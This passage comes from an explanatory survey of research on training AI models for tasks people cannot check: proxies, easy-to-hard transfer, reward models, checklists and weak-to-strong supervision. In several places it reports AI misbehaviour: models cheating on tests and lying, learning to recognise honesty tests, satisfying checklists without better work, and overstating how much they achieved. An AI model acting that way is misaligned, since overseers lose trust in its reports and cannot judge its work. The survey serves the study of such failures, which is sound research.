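The person's-verdict function is perfect on short programs but wrong on 30% of long ones, so it fails the first condition. The second could fail if a new generation of models learned to recognise honesty tests. A research model might still predict the results correctly, but this would no longer indicate that it could design an experiment to catch dishonesty. The third fails if the research model gets worse at its work when the systems it studies are unfamiliar. Bowkis and colleagues worry less about the last two conditions, partly because of online learning. This seems right for performance on the proxy, which developers can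 keep measuring, but those measurements wouldn't show whether it still predicted performance on the true task.

Checking the first condition, that the proxy predicts performance on the true task, is circular. It requires measuring performance on the true task, and the developer turned to a proxy because nobody could do that. In the honesty example, the proxy also inherits any fault in the existing tests. If they don't measure honesty, a model can predict their results perfectly without learning much about honesty.

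In the programming example, just thirteen reliable verdicts could nearly rule out a model that gives people's verdicts. Such a model has a 70% chance of being right about any one long program, so its chance of being right about thirteen chosen at random is 0.7 to the thirteenth power, or about 1%. The developer could get these reliable verdicts if a team of engineers could establish the truth about each program by spending a month on it.

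The thirteen verdicts would not rule out a model that gives the answer a team of engineers would reach after studying the question for a month. That model would be good enough for most software, but much less reassuring for a safety assessment of an advanced AI system, because even that much expert attention may not be enough to get the answer right.

Bowkis and colleagues see two possible solutions. Researchers could learn enough about generalisation to predict what a model will do on the true task without measuring it. Or they could use scalable oversight to help people judge the true task better. A good enough oversight method would make the proxy unnecessary in principle, since developers could train on the method's judgements instead. But if each judgement takes a lot of resources, it may make more sense to train on the proxy and use oversight only to check a few results.

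### Leike's optimism and Pfau's reply

Many researchers expect truthful answers to carry over from D to D* anyway. In *A naive alignment strategy and optimism about generalization*, Christiano reported that a large fraction of the optimists he had talked to over seven years expected this of smart enough models. The view is intuitive because a capable model already represents many facts about the world, and "answer as well as you can" is a short rule that fits all the labels. Christiano had mostly avoided relying on it because he feared that models would learn to say what people would say. Others were more pessimistic. One commenter on *Experimentally evaluating whether honesty generalizes* roughly estimated the chance of a negative result at more than 80%.

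Another hope is that training on an ever wider range of checkable tasks will also improve uncheckable work. Bowkis and colleagues do not count models' skill at writing as evidence for this, because writing is a fuzzy task that people can still judge.

Jan Leike, who leads Anthropic's Alignment Science team, made a different optimistic case in *Alignment is not solved* (January 2026). He had been nervous in early 2025, when several new models cheated on tests and lied. By the end of the year, models were doing much better in automated audits, in which one AI model tries to provoke bad behaviour and another grades the result. Fairly simple additions to the training data had reduced some kinds of misbehaviour to almost zero.

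Leike accepts that this is alignment "on easy mode", because people can still read and understand what models produce. He also concedes that his team had made little progress on hard fuzzy tasks, despite working on them for much of 2025. His plan mostly avoids the jump to D*. Researchers need only build a model as good as they are at alignment research, and he expects they can check its work because it is in their own field. That model could then work out how to align systems that people cannot check.

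Seth Herd of the Astera Institute, interviewed for Transformer's *Can we ever trust AI to watch over itself?*, thinks good behaviour in limited assistant roles is very little evidence about how more capable models will behave when they work independently. Leike's audits go beyond ordinary assistance by including scenarios meant to tempt a model into serious misbehaviour, but an audit can count misbehaviour only if people or other models recognise it.

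Jacob Pfau, one of Bowkis's co-authors, replied under Leike's post that the move from checkable to uncheckable work may get harder as models improve. At present, human writing links the two. Mathematicians publish explanations along with their proofs, so a model can learn how a good explanation relates to a correct proof. No such examples exist for work beyond human ability, and Pfau expects developers to rely more on people's preferences there, which he considers much less reliable. He also doubts that reviewers can pick out the parts of a project that need judgement and check only those, because even a routine piece of code involves dozens of small choices about what to plot or which patterns in the results to mention.

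Leike answered that most of those small choices don't matter much. He also saw no need to go far beyond human examples, since developers could collect data from alignment researchers doing the work that the developers want to automate. He left how to go further to the automated researcher.

So the plan depends on how much human-level research people can check. Redwood Research's *Current AIs seem pretty misaligned to me* (2026) gives some reason for doubt. It describes how work with current models on hard-to-check tasks often seems to go well until the user discovers that the models achieved much less than it seemed. This evidence comes from experience rather than measurement, and it can include only problems that somebody eventually noticed. But it concerns models that Leike regards as still on the easy side of the line.

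Pfau also worries about research taste, the sense of which ideas are worth pursuing. Experienced scientists find theirs hard to explain, and a model that does many papers' worth of work in a week might develop better taste than theirs, which nobody else could assess. Data from human researchers wouldn't contain this better taste, and training the model to match those researchers might make its taste worse. Developers would then have to let the model choose research directions for reasons they could not check, or give up much of the speed that made automation attractive.

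## Training on similar material that can be checked

Developers who cannot get reliable labels for the true task have to train on a proxy, and every proxy leaves out some part of that task. To measure how much of the skill learned on the proxy carries over, researchers usually simulate this situation with hard questions that people can answer. They train a model without those answers and use them only to score it at the end.

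### Kinds of proxy

The simplest proxy is an easier version of the same task, such as reviewing short programs instead of long ones. Bowkis and colleagues recommend two kinds of proxy that keep more of the difficulty. One uses tasks that experts can judge and non-experts can't, with the experts' answers held back (also a common way to test oversight methods). The other uses research problems that people solved after the model's training data ended. Developers can also plant flaws in good work, or train on a related subject where a program can check the answers.

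| Proxy | Example | What it keeps | What it loses |
|---|---|---|---|
| Easier instances of the same task | Reviewing short programs instead of long ones | The kind of work and the standard for judging it | Whatever makes the hard instances hard to judge |
| Questions with known but withheld answers | A medical question that a specialist has already answered | The difficulty, for anyone without the answer | Questions that no expert can answer |
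| Finished research, or events after the training data ended | Predicting the result of an experiment published last month | Real uncertainty about how things will turn out | Unsettled questions, and projects that people gave up |
| Work with planted flaws | A research paper in which somebody has altered a step | The look of real work, plus a known error | Errors that nobody thought to plant |
| Neighbouring domains with automatic checks | Programming problems with tests, in place of designing experiments | Long reasoning, with plenty of reliable rewards | Decisions about what is worth studying and what a result means |

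Bowkis and colleagues suggest giving an AI agent the notes, code and meeting records from a completed project and measuring how well it continues the work compared with people. They also suggest comparing proxies by training several models, each on a different proxy, and seeing which does best on problems solved after the training data ended. This partly addresses the problem that nobody can measure performance on the true task. The comparison works best with older, weaker models, because more research has finished since their training data ended, but the model a developer cares about is the newest one.

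Published results are also a biased sample. People rarely write up the projects they abandon, so a model trained to predict published conclusions may learn that most ideas work.

A developer can easily plant as many flaws as needed, but these may not resemble the flaws that ordinary training leaves behind, which Wen and colleagues' detector could barely pick out. Bowkis and colleagues propose a tougher exercise, in which one team prompts a model to hide errors in a collection of research papers and another team looks for them with AI help. The errors that the second team missed would be closer to the ones worth worrying about.

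### Third-grade questions and college questions

Hase, Bansal and colleagues (2024), in *The Unreasonable Effectiveness of Easy Training Data for Hard Tasks*, tested the simplest proxy, easier questions. They wanted "hard" to mean hard for people to label correctly, and no single measure captures that, so they used seven. Six describe the question as people see it: its school grade, an expert's rating, the kind of thinking it requires (from remembering a fact to evaluating an argument), question length, answer length, and the number of reasoning steps. The seventh is how badly several smaller language models did on it. The measures were only weakly correlated.

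Their main measure compares three scores on the same hard test questions:

share of gap recovered = (score after easy examples − score with no examples) / (score after hard examples − score with no examples)

Suppose a model gets 50% of the hard questions right with no examples, 60% after seeing hard examples and 58% after seeing easy ones. Easy examples then produce 8 of the 10 points gained from hard examples, or 80%. The main experiments gave Llama-2-70b, a language model that Meta released in 2023, eight or ten solved questions in its prompt.

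| Test questions | Easy examples | Hard examples | Share of gap recovered, with 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| School science | Grades 3–5 | Grade 8 | 96% ± 10 |
| Science and mathematics exams | High school | College | 97% ± 59 |
| Trivia that combines several facts | 1–2 facts | 4–5 facts | 72% ± 93 |
| Arithmetic word problems | 2–3 steps | 6–11 steps | 79% ± 60 |

Hase and colleagues summarise these results as 70% to 100% of the gap. The point estimates fall in that range, but only the one for school science is at all precise. The interval for trivia runs from −21% to 165%, so easy examples may not have helped there at all. The estimates are imprecise partly because the gap is often small. Ten examples of mixed difficulty raised the model's score on the exam questions from 48% to 57%, and dividing by such a small difference magnifies any noise.

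The paper also tests a much bigger jump, from third-grade science to college exams. *The unreasonable effectiveness of easy training data* (Hase, 2024), a blog post about the paper, reports that Mixtral-8x7B did almost as well on college questions after third-grade examples as after college ones. For Llama-2-70b, eighth-grade examples recovered 74% of the gap, and even third-grade examples recovered 57%.

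Ten easy questions can hardly have taught the model college physics. Hase and colleagues think the examples draw out knowledge the model already had from its original training text, and do so about equally well whatever their difficulty. To test whether the examples only show the model how to lay out an answer, they also wrote trivially simple questions in the same format. Scores on hard questions still depended on how hard the examples were, so the examples seem to convey something besides the layout.

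Training on easy examples can work better than training on hard ones when the hard ones have more wrong labels. Hase and colleagues mislabelled 10% of the easy questions and 20% of the hard ones, and found that training on the easy questions gave better results on hard college questions. That gap is realistic, since even people with PhDs can get as many as 40% of questions wrong in some specialised areas of physics.

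Hase and colleagues acknowledge two relevant weaknesses in their study. They could not confirm that the test questions were absent from the models' training text, and a model that had memorised the answers would look like one that had generalised. Every hard question also had a reliable human answer, so high scores don't show whether a model has learned to give true answers or the answers people would give.

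### A reward model trained on easy mathematics

Checking a solution is usually easier than finding one. In *Easy-to-Hard Generalization*, Sun, Yu and colleagues (2024) reasoned that skill at checking might therefore carry over to harder problems than skill at solving does, and that developers should rely on the reward model to generalize from easy problems to hard ones. They used MATH, a set of 12,500 competition problems graded from level 1 to level 5. They took both problems and solutions from levels 1 to 3, but only the problems from levels 4 and 5, as if nobody could solve them.

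Reward models trained on the easy problems scored each step of a solution for correctness, and some also scored the final answer. Unlike an answer key, these models can score a solution to a problem that nobody has solved.

One use for the scores is weighted voting. The model writes many solutions to a problem, and the answer with the highest total score wins. Suppose three solutions give the answer 12, with scores of 0.1, 0.2 and 0.1, while two give the answer 7, with scores of 0.8 and 0.7. The answer 12 would win a simple majority vote, but 7 wins the weighted vote by 1.5 to 0.4.

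With weighted voting over 1,024 solutions per problem, a 34-billion-parameter model trained only on easy problems got 52.5% of the test problems right. The best score for a simple majority vote, with a similarly trained model of the same size, was 46.0%, from 256 solutions. Sun and colleagues report that weighted voting helped most on the hard problems. Picking the single highest-scoring solution worked less well than voting. They suspect that it favored solutions the reward model had wrongly scored highly, much as training against raters favors errors that the raters miss.

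Sun and colleagues also used the reward model for reinforcement learning, with a smaller model of seven billion parameters:

| Training | Levels 1–3 | Levels 4–5 | All levels |
|---|---|---|---|
| Imitating solutions to easy problems | 44.1% | 14.9% | 28.8% |
| Then reinforcement learning on easy problems, rewarded for correct answers | 50.8% | 15.3% | 32.2% |
| Or reinforcement learning on all problems, with the reward model added | 53.8% | 16.0% | 34.0% |

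The score of 34.0% was slightly higher than the 33.0% from an earlier method trained on problems of every level. But nearly all of the improvement was on easy problems. The averages imply that about 262 of the 500 test problems were hard, so the rise from 14.9% to 16.0% on hard problems is three more problems solved. In a second run with different training solutions, the score on hard problems rose from 12.2% to 14.9%, or seven more problems. Reinforcement learning on easy problems alone had already achieved most of that gain.

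The results for programming look more like those for voting. When a reward model trained only on introductory problems chose the best of sixteen programs, the share of interview-level problems solved rose from 3.3% to 10.7%. The number of competition problems solved rose from zero to three out of 100.

A checker trained on easy problems was quite good at picking out correct solutions that the model could already sometimes produce. The experiments are much weaker evidence that training a model against the checker will let it solve many hard problems it could not solve before. They also cover only mathematics and programming, where one wrong step usually makes the whole solution wrong.

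### Ten levels of difficulty

Kordi, Nayak and colleagues (2025), in *Revisiting Generalization Across Difficulty Levels*, found much less transfer than either of these studies. They ignored human opinions of difficulty and let language models define it, using a method that examiners developed for school tests. Each model has an ability, each question has a difficulty, and the two together give the chance of a correct answer:

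P(correct) = 1 / (1 + e^−(ability − difficulty))

This is the same curve that turns reward-model scores into predicted choices, so a model has a 50% chance of correctly answering a question whose difficulty equals its ability. Kordi and colleagues estimated the abilities and difficulties that best fit existing results from a public leaderboard. For MATH, they had the answers of 4,437 models to 1,324 problems. Newer models that were not used in the estimates also did worse on the questions rated harder, which suggests that the ratings were sound.

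They sorted each of six sets of questions into ten equal groups by difficulty, trained a model on one group and tested it on the other nine. They did this for every group and for seven models with one to fourteen billion parameters.

Training helped most on questions of nearly the same difficulty, and the benefit shrank as the difference grew. On a broad set of exam questions called MMLU-Pro, models trained on the easiest tenth improved on the next few tenths but did poorly on the harder half, and some ended up worse than before training. Training on hard questions transferred no better to easy ones, and on a set of reasoning puzzles it made models worse at them. There were exceptions, such as arithmetic word problems, where Qwen models transferred moderately well but Llama models mostly did not.

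Kordi and colleagues blame the earlier optimism mainly on human measures of difficulty, which had little to do with what models find hard. The strongest correlation they found was 0.56, between answer length and difficulty for models in MATH. In MMLU-Pro the same correlation was −0.28, so longer answers went with slightly easier questions. The number of reasoning steps correlated with difficulty at 0.49 in the arithmetic problems and −0.08 in MATH. If the questions people label "hard" include many that models find easy, a model can do well on them without generalizing to much harder questions. Comparing ten difficulty groups instead of two or three also allows for larger jumps in difficulty.

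Kordi and colleagues also compared each trained model with the same model before training, and did not test any model on the difficulty group it was trained on. They therefore have no score for a model trained on the hardest questions and tested on others just as hard, and without that score readers cannot calculate what share of the gap easy training recovers. On school science, training barely changed the scores at any level, so there was hardly any gain to transfer. Their models had already been through instruction training, so further examples probably had less to draw out than in the raw Llama-2 model. They did not train any reward models, so they did not test Sun and colleagues' claim about checking.

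Which measure of difficulty matters depends on what the developer is worried about. Human measures are the relevant ones for deciding whether an example belongs in D or D*, because that depends on how well people can judge it. It would be good news if models found many of the examples in D* easy. But some work, probably including research on the safety of advanced AI, will be hard for people to judge and hard for models to do. For that work, the results of Kordi and colleagues are the more relevant warning. Even Hase and colleagues saw transfer weaken over their largest jump in difficulty.

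### Reward models that switch subjects

A developer may need a reward model to work on different subjects as well as harder questions. To test this, Clymer, Baker and colleagues assembled 69 pairs of datasets for *Generalization Analogies* (2023). For each pair, they trained a reward model on one dataset and tested it on the other, where it had to choose which of two responses better followed an instruction. They compare this to testing aircraft parts in a wind tunnel. Nobody can test whether a method generalizes to work beyond human judgement, but a method that fails on smaller shifts is unlikely to succeed there.

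In one of many strong results, a reward model based on LLaMA-30B, trained only to judge answers to Python programming problems, picked the better answer to questions about American history 84% of the time. Guessing would give 50%. The model's accuracy was 87% of what it could reach when trained on history itself (about 97%).

Good answers to history questions and programming questions both follow the instruction, and both sound like something a helpful, competent person would write. Clymer and colleagues therefore made test examples in which a response can have one of these features without the other. In one set, the instruction forbids something and mentions that a person would get $100 for doing it anyway. Reward models trained on ordinary instructions often preferred the response that disobeyed. They also preferred accurate answers when the instruction was to give inaccurate ones, and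 they favoured some common misconceptions.

To see what the reward models had learned instead, Clymer and colleagues compared them with the crude rule of choosing whichever response was more predictable to the original language model. The trained reward model's choices matched this rule on 70% of the test examples and the correct answer on only 66%. The cause is unclear. If the reward model had learned the rule because predictable responses tended to be the good ones in its training data, the effect should have been much stronger in datasets where that was more often true, but it was only slightly stronger (a correlation of 0.2). Clymer and colleagues also suggest that models rely on qualities that are common in internet text, such as agreeableness.

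Larger models did better on big changes of subject, but on average they did no better on examples designed to show whether a model had learned the wrong lesson. A developer who tested only changes of subject would see steady progress and miss this second result.

Clymer and colleagues made a benchmark from fifteen of the hardest pairs and tried seven ways of adapting a reward model. They scored each by how much it improved on the predictability rule, as a percentage of what the model was capable of. Training on the test subject itself would have gained about 48%. Standard fine-tuning gained 4%, and the best method, which looks for a direction in the model's internal activations that separates good responses from bad ones, gained 12%. Even that method did no better than guessing on six of the fifteen pairs. The researchers picked these pairs partly because fine-tuning did badly on them, so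 the figures are weak evidence of how often reward models fail in general.

So a reward model that fits its labels may have learned to predict true verdicts, to predict people's verdicts, or to prefer whatever sounds like ordinary helpful text. The experiments also suggest that a developer can sometimes detect this last preference with examples designed to reveal it, at least where people can still tell which response is right. Clymer and colleagues point out that a reward model used for training has to do well in the worst case as well as on average, because the model being trained may find the cases the reward model gets wrong.

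### Checklists

Instead of hoping that a reward model has learned the right standard, developers can write the standard down. Gunjal, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Rubrics as Rewards*, used a separate checklist for every question. A strong language model read a reference answer to the question and wrote 7 to 20 items that a good answer should satisfy. During training, a smaller model acting as judge marked each item as met or not, and the reward was

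reward = total weight of the items met / total weight of all items

Essential checklist items had a weight of 1.0, items about avoiding a common mistake 0.9, important items 0.7 and optional items 0.3. In another version, the judge read the checklist but gave a single overall score out of ten.

Gunjal and colleagues trained a seven-billion-parameter model on medical and science questions. With the overall-score version, the model scored up to 31% higher on HealthBench, a test made up of clinical conversations, than it did when trained with a judge that had no checklist. On a multiple-choice science test, it scored up to 7% higher. Both figures are relative improvements, not percentage points. The science result is stronger evidence because that test has an answer key. HealthBench also uses checklists written by doctors, and the same model did the judging in training and in the test, so some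 of the improvement may come from learning to write for checklists.

A further experiment on HealthBench shows what the checklist and the reference answer each contributed:

| Reward during training | HealthBench score |
|---|---|
| Judge's overall rating | 23.9% |
| Judge's rating, compared with a reference answer | 31.7% |
| Checklist that a model wrote without a reference answer | 32.0% |
| Checklist that a model wrote from a reference answer | 35.9% |
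| Checklist that people wrote | 34.8% |

The checklist was useful even without a reference answer, which is encouraging because nobody has reference answers for D*. But the model that wrote it had presumably learned a lot of medicine, and doctors had already worked out what a good reply should contain. A generic checklist, which used the same items for every question, did worse than specific ones because it missed what mattered in each case. On a task that nobody can judge, choosing the specific items may be as hard as judging the answers.

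Gunjal and colleagues also tested the judges with planted flaws. They took about 3,000 answers that medical practitioners had approved, made a flawed version of each, and checked how often a judge scored the original higher. Judges of every size did so more often when they used checklists, and small judges improved the most. The test covers only the kinds of flaws that the researchers chose to introduce.

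An answer can meet every item on a checklist and still be bad. Suppose a checklist for a question about chest pain has four weighted items: tell the person to call an ambulance (1.0), avoid dismissing the symptoms (0.9), ask about current medication (0.7), and explain the likely tests (0.3). One answer does all four but also recommends a dangerous dose of a drug. It gets a perfect 2.9 / 2.9 because no item mentions doses. Another answer is entirely correct but doesn't ask about medication, so it gets 2.2 / 2.9, or 0.76, and training favours the dangerous answer over it.

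Adding an item about doses would fix this example, but a flaw in how the parts fit together is harder to fix. Gunjal and colleagues want each item to stand alone, so that a judge needs no outside context or specialist knowledge to assess it. This makes judging easier but leaves out much of what specialists look for. A checklist for a safety report might ask whether the report discusses how far its experiments rely on the same assumptions. A page that discusses this incorrectly would satisfy the item unless the judge could spot the error, so the original problem would remain.

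Later work mostly treats checklists as one reward among several. The 2026 survey *From Holistic Evaluation to Structured Criteria* describes a study in which combining automatic checks for closed questions with checklists for open ones worked better than using either alone. In mathematics, some researchers use checklists to penalise bad reasoning that happens to reach the right answer, which a check of the final answer would miss. In *Expert-Guided Rubrics as Dense Reward Signals for Reinforcement Learning in Non-Verifiable Domains*, Bansal, Amer and colleagues (2026) use subject experts to guide the checklists for AI agents, which should help where experts know what to look for.

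### A few expert comments at a time

A checklist written before training cannot anticipate every way a model will find to satisfy it. Ye and Benton (2026), in *Efficiently Aligning Language Models with Online Natural Language Feedback*, therefore go back to the expert during training. Their proxy is a weak model that grades outputs in place of the expert, and they keep correcting it as the outputs change. In the version with a checklist, the procedure goes like this:

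1. Have the expert grade some of the model's outputs and explain the grades in writing.
2. Turn these explanations into a checklist for the proxy. Write several versions, and keep the three whose grades agree best with the expert's.
3. Train the model against the proxy's grades for 50 steps.
4. Ask the expert to grade about 100 new outputs.
5. If the expert's grades have held up, go back to step 3. If they have clearly fallen, go back to step 1 and collect comments on the new outputs.

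The check in step 4 matters because training against the weak proxy improves the expert's grades at first, then lowers them within a few hundred steps. Ye and Benton found this damage hard to undo, so it is better to stop early. In another version, they fine-tuned the proxy on the expert's gradings instead of giving it a checklist. This made the proxy more robust, and they could update it at fixed intervals without waiting for the grades to fall.

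Ye and Benton tried the method on two tasks. Qwen3-8B, a small open model, wrote short stories, and Anthropic's Claude Haiku 4.5 wrote plans for experiments in alignment research. The "expert" was a stronger language model, Claude Opus 4.1 for the stories and Opus 4.5 for the plans. They first trained directly on the expert's grades, which raised those grades by 39 points out of 100 for stories and 18 for plans. They treated these gains as the maximum and measured how much of them each cheaper method achieved.

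| Task | Proxy | Share of the full gain | Expert gradings needed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stories | Weak model, never updated | 8% | Only to decide when to stop |
| Stories | Updated checklist | Up to 35% | About 50 times fewer |
| Stories | Fine-tuned, least data | About 80% | Up to 20 times fewer |
| Stories | Fine-tuned, most data | 100% | 3 times fewer |
| Research plans | Weak model, never updated | 39% | Only to decide when to stop |
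| Research plans | Updated checklist | About 35% | About 30 times fewer |
| Research plans | Fine-tuned | 100% | 10 times fewer |

Fine-tuning was clearly better than checklists. For the research plans, updating the checklist was no better than leaving the proxy unchanged. For the stories, most of the benefit came from the first update. After that, the model's stories got nearly full marks on each new checklist almost at once, while the expert's grades stopped rising. This is fairly direct evidence that a model can satisfy a checklist without producing better work, even when the checklist's author has just read the model's latest attempts.

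The expert's written comments were more useful than the numerical grades. A proxy trained only on the grades stopped being useful within 200 steps of every update, while one trained only on the comments did as well as one trained on both. Unlike a grade of 60, a comment that nothing in the story leads up to the ending identifies a specific flaw, which the proxy can also look for in other stories.

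Ye and Benton also worked out a rough way to predict whether a proxy will help. For a small amount of training,

change in expert's grade ≈ η × average of (expert's grade × proxy's advantage)

where η depends on how large the training steps are, and an output's advantage is how far its proxy grade is above or below the average for the same prompt. Say the model writes two stories. The proxy puts story A two points above their average and story B two points below, while the expert gives A 60 and B 50. The average is (60 × 2 − 50 × 2) / 2 = 10, which is positive, so training should improve the expert's grades. If the expert had preferred B by the same margin, it would be −10. The prediction holds only for outputs like the ones measured. As training changed the outputs, the agreement between proxy and expert declined, and in later rounds the expert's grades sometimes fell even though the agreement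 was still positive.

The savings in labour are large, but the remaining work is not trivial. The checklist method for stories used about 3,000 expert gradings. At twenty minutes each, these would take a human expert 1,000 hours, or half a working year, compared with about 25 years for training directly on the expert's grades. Ye and Benton ran each method only once or twice, and a human expert may well be less consistent than a language model.

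More importantly, the method assumes that the expert's judgement is right. Ye and Benton say they address the case where experts can judge the work but cannot keep up with the amount of it. Their experiments define the expert's grade as the ground truth, so the expert's systematic errors would not show up in the results. If the expert shared the bias of the raters in the earlier worked example, each round of comments would teach the proxy to prefer persuasive errors, and the check in step 4 would never stop the training.

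## Training on a weaker supervisor's labels, or on none

Developers who train on a proxy replace the hard examples with ones that can be labeled correctly. They could instead keep the hard examples and accept some wrong labels, hoping that a capable model will become more accurate than the labels it learned from. They could also use no labels and search for a set of answers that is consistent according to the model. Both approaches assume that the model already has most of the knowledge it needs, and that training only has to get the model to use it.

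### A small model in place of the person

Burns, Izmailov and colleagues (2023), in *Weak-to-Strong Generalization*, tried the first approach at OpenAI. They wanted to know what would happen when people supervised models much more capable than themselves. They had no such models to test, so they moved everything down a level. A small model took the place of the person, and a much larger one took the place of the superhuman system. The experiment has three steps:

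1. Train the small model on half of the data, with correct labels. Then have it label the other half, where it makes some mistakes.
2. Train the large model on the small model's labels.
3. Train another copy of the large model on correct labels, to see how well it could have done.

*Weak-to-strong generalisation* occurs when the large model, or student, outperforms the supervisor whose labels it learned from. Burns and colleagues measure it by the *performance gap recovered* (PGR):

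PGR = (student's score − supervisor's score) / (score with correct labels − supervisor's score)

If the supervisor gets 60% of the test questions right, the large model gets 90% when trained on correct labels, and the student gets 75%, the PGR is (75 − 60) / (90 − 60) = 0.5. A PGR of 0 means the student only matched its supervisor, and a PGR of 1 means the wrong labels did no harm. Even a high PGR can leave many errors. In this example, a PGR of 0.8 would put the student at 84%, so it would get about one question in six wrong, compared with one in ten for the model trained on correct labels.

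Two of the three scores in the formula come from models trained on correct labels, and calculating any of them requires correct answers to the test questions. On a real task where nobody can judge the answers, a developer could train the student but could not calculate the PGR.

### Good results on language tasks, poor ones on reward modelling

Burns and colleagues used models from the GPT-4 family, the largest pretrained with about ten million times as much compute as the smallest. They tested three kinds of task. The first was 22 sets of yes-or-no questions about language, covering subjects such as ethics, common sense and the mood of a text. The second was finding the best move in chess puzzles. The third was reward modelling, using data used to train ChatGPT's reward models.

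| Task | PGR after plain training on weak labels | What improved it |
|---|---|---|
| Language questions | Above 20% even with very weak supervisors, and often above 50% for the largest students | A confidence term, which raised it from about 25% to nearly 80% for the widest gap |
| Chess puzzles | Near zero with the smallest supervisors, and up to 40% or more when student and supervisor were closer in size | Passing labels up through two models of intermediate size |
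| Reward modelling | About 10%, and almost never above 20% | Extra training on the text of the replies, without the preferences, which added 10 to 20 points |

Students beat their supervisors in nearly every pairing. This is surprising because the training rewards a student only for matching the supervisor's labels, and a perfect match would give a PGR of zero.

But results were worst on reward modelling, the task closest to how human feedback is used in practice. Burns and colleagues concluded that plain RLHF will probably scale poorly to superhuman models. The "correct" labels for this task were themselves people's preferences, so a student with a PGR of 1 would predict what raters choose, including any persuasive errors they all approve of.

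PGR can also be positive when training on weak labels makes a student lose some of its ability. In the chess results, some students with very weak supervisors beat those supervisors but did worse than the same large model with no chess training beyond the games in its original training text.

### The confidence term

A student that trains on weak labels for long enough starts to copy their mistakes. In reward modelling, when the student was much larger than its supervisor, its accuracy rose and then fell within the first pass through the data. A developer who wanted to stop at the peak would need correct labels to find it, as in the earlier worked example of training on raters' approval.

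To reduce the copying, Burns and colleagues added a term to the training loss that rewards the student for being confident in its own answers, even when they contradict the supervisor. The effect is the same as training the student towards a blend of the two:

target = (1 − α) × supervisor's probability + α × student's own answer, rounded to 0 or 1

The largest students used an α of up to 0.75. Suppose the supervisor gives a statement a 30% chance of being true, while the student gives it 80%, which rounds to 1. Plain training would pull the student down towards 30%. With the extra term, the target is 0.25 × 0.3 + 0.75 × 1 = 0.825, so the student still classifies the statement as true. The student's predictions aren't yet useful early in training, so α starts at zero and rises over the first fifth of training.

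Students trained with the confidence term copied fewer of the supervisor's mistakes and depended less on when training stopped. On language tasks with a wide gap between supervisor and student, stopping when the student's true accuracy peaked would have added about 15 points to the performance gap recovered (PGR) under plain training, but only about 5 with the confidence term.

The term also reinforces the student's confident mistakes. It helps when the student is usually right where it disagrees with the supervisor, which is likely for a large model with a very weak supervisor and less likely when the two are close in ability. Burns and colleagues found that the term made smaller students slightly worse. Their data was balanced between true and false, so they set the cut-off for rounding so that exactly half the answers in each batch became 1. On a real task, the developer would have to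 estimate that share from the weak labels.

### Why a student can beat its teacher

Oh, Song and Yun (2025), in *From Linear to Nonlinear*, analyse a case simple enough for proofs. Their data resemble pictures made up of patches, each containing an easy clue to the right label, a hard clue, or irrelevant background. For pictures of animals, the easy clue might be a face and the hard one a tail. The teacher is a simple network that can learn only the easy clue and does no better than chance on pictures without it. The student is a larger network that could in principle label every picture correctly.

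For example, a teacher might label 1,000 pictures of dogs and cats, of which 500 show only the face, 400 show both face and tail, and 100 show only the tail. The teacher correctly labels the 900 with faces and half of the rest, so its labels are 95% correct. Of the 500 pictures with tails, 450 have the right label, which is plenty for a student to learn how a dog's tail differs from a cat's. The student can then get all 1,000 right, including the 50 that the teacher mislabelled. It would have to memorise irrelevant details of each picture's background to reproduce those 50 mistakes.

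Oh and colleagues proved that with enough data, ordinary training produces a student that makes almost no errors on new pictures, even though its answers still differ from some of the labels it trained on. When they continued training until the student matched every label, its accuracy fell to about the teacher's level. With less data, the student memorises the teacher's mistakes, and whether this harms its performance on new pictures depends on how many pictures it trained on.

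The proof requires pictures with both clues to be much more common than pictures with only the hard one. The pictures with both clues connect the one the teacher can recognise to the one it can't. In human supervision, the equivalent would be cases where people reach the right verdict for reasons they understand and the model can also detect deeper evidence for it. There would be no such cases if a safety assessment depended entirely on concepts that people lack.

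In this model the teacher's mistakes on the hard pictures are random. Burns and colleagues compared random mistakes with more regular ones in experiments on science questions. When they flipped labels at random, students became much more accurate than the labels. They then built supervisors that used only some of the features available to the student, so that the student could reproduce the supervisors' mistakes exactly. These supervisors' labels were as accurate as the randomly flipped ones, but the students hardly improved on them.

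To see why, suppose that 60% of labels are correct and that a student treats 100 similar questions alike. If the mistakes are random, there is about a 97% chance that most of those 100 labels are correct, and the student can then learn the right answer from them. But the same 40% error rate could come from a supervisor that always misjudges two kinds of question out of five, in which case all 100 labels for each of those kinds are wrong. Oh and colleagues discuss earlier theoretical work with a similar conclusion, that students improve on their teachers when they cannot fit the teachers' mistakes.

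The human mistakes that make a task hard to supervise mostly follow regular patterns, which a student model may learn easily. In another experiment by Burns and colleagues, the wrong labels were all on the longest questions, and students learned to copy them much faster than they copied a small model's mistakes.

### Where the analogy with people may fail

Burns and colleagues give two main reasons why their results may be too optimistic. One is that their students were bad at imitating their supervisors. Larger students agreed less with their supervisors' mistakes, and nothing in their original training had taught them to predict small language models. But future models will probably be very good at predicting people, which would make the human simulator in the vault example much easier to learn.

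One experiment made imitation trivial by adding a sentence to every question that gave the supervisor's answer. The average PGR fell from about 0.2 to 0.002 with plain training, and from about 0.8 to 0.046 with the confidence term. This is an extreme case, but it suggests that most of the benefit in the main experiments depended on the supervisor's mistakes being hard to copy.

The other reason is that the students had probably already seen people do these tasks well. Simple science questions with correct answers are common on the internet, so a few weak labels may be enough to bring out that knowledge, but nobody has written down correct answers to questions beyond human ability. Burns and colleagues partly checked this with image models that had learned from pictures without labels. AlexNet, an old image classifier that was right 56.6% of the time, supervised a model that could reach 74.9%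 with correct labels. The student reached 64.2%, for a PGR of about 42%. Weak labels can therefore bring out knowledge that a model has never seen expressed as labels, at least for recognising everyday objects.

Burns and colleagues also measured only how accurately reward models predicted preferences, and did not train other models against them. They leave that training for later work, along with a more direct test of the analogy, in which third-grade children would supervise the strongest models.

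### Claude agents search for better methods

A program can calculate a PGR when it has the answers, so researchers can also leave the search for better training methods to AI agents. Anthropic's *Automated Alignment Researchers* (2026) reports a trial of this, and *Automated Weak-to-Strong Researcher*, by Wen, Qiu and colleagues, gives the technical details. The supervisor was a Qwen model with half a billion parameters, and the student was a newer Qwen model with four billion. The main task was to predict which of two chat replies people preferred.

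Two of the researchers spent seven days tuning four existing methods and reached a PGR of 0.23. Nine agents running Claude Opus 4.6 then worked for five more days, about 800 agent-hours in total, and reached 0.97. Each agent had its own workspace and a vague research direction, and could read the others' findings and code. The whole search cost about $18,000.

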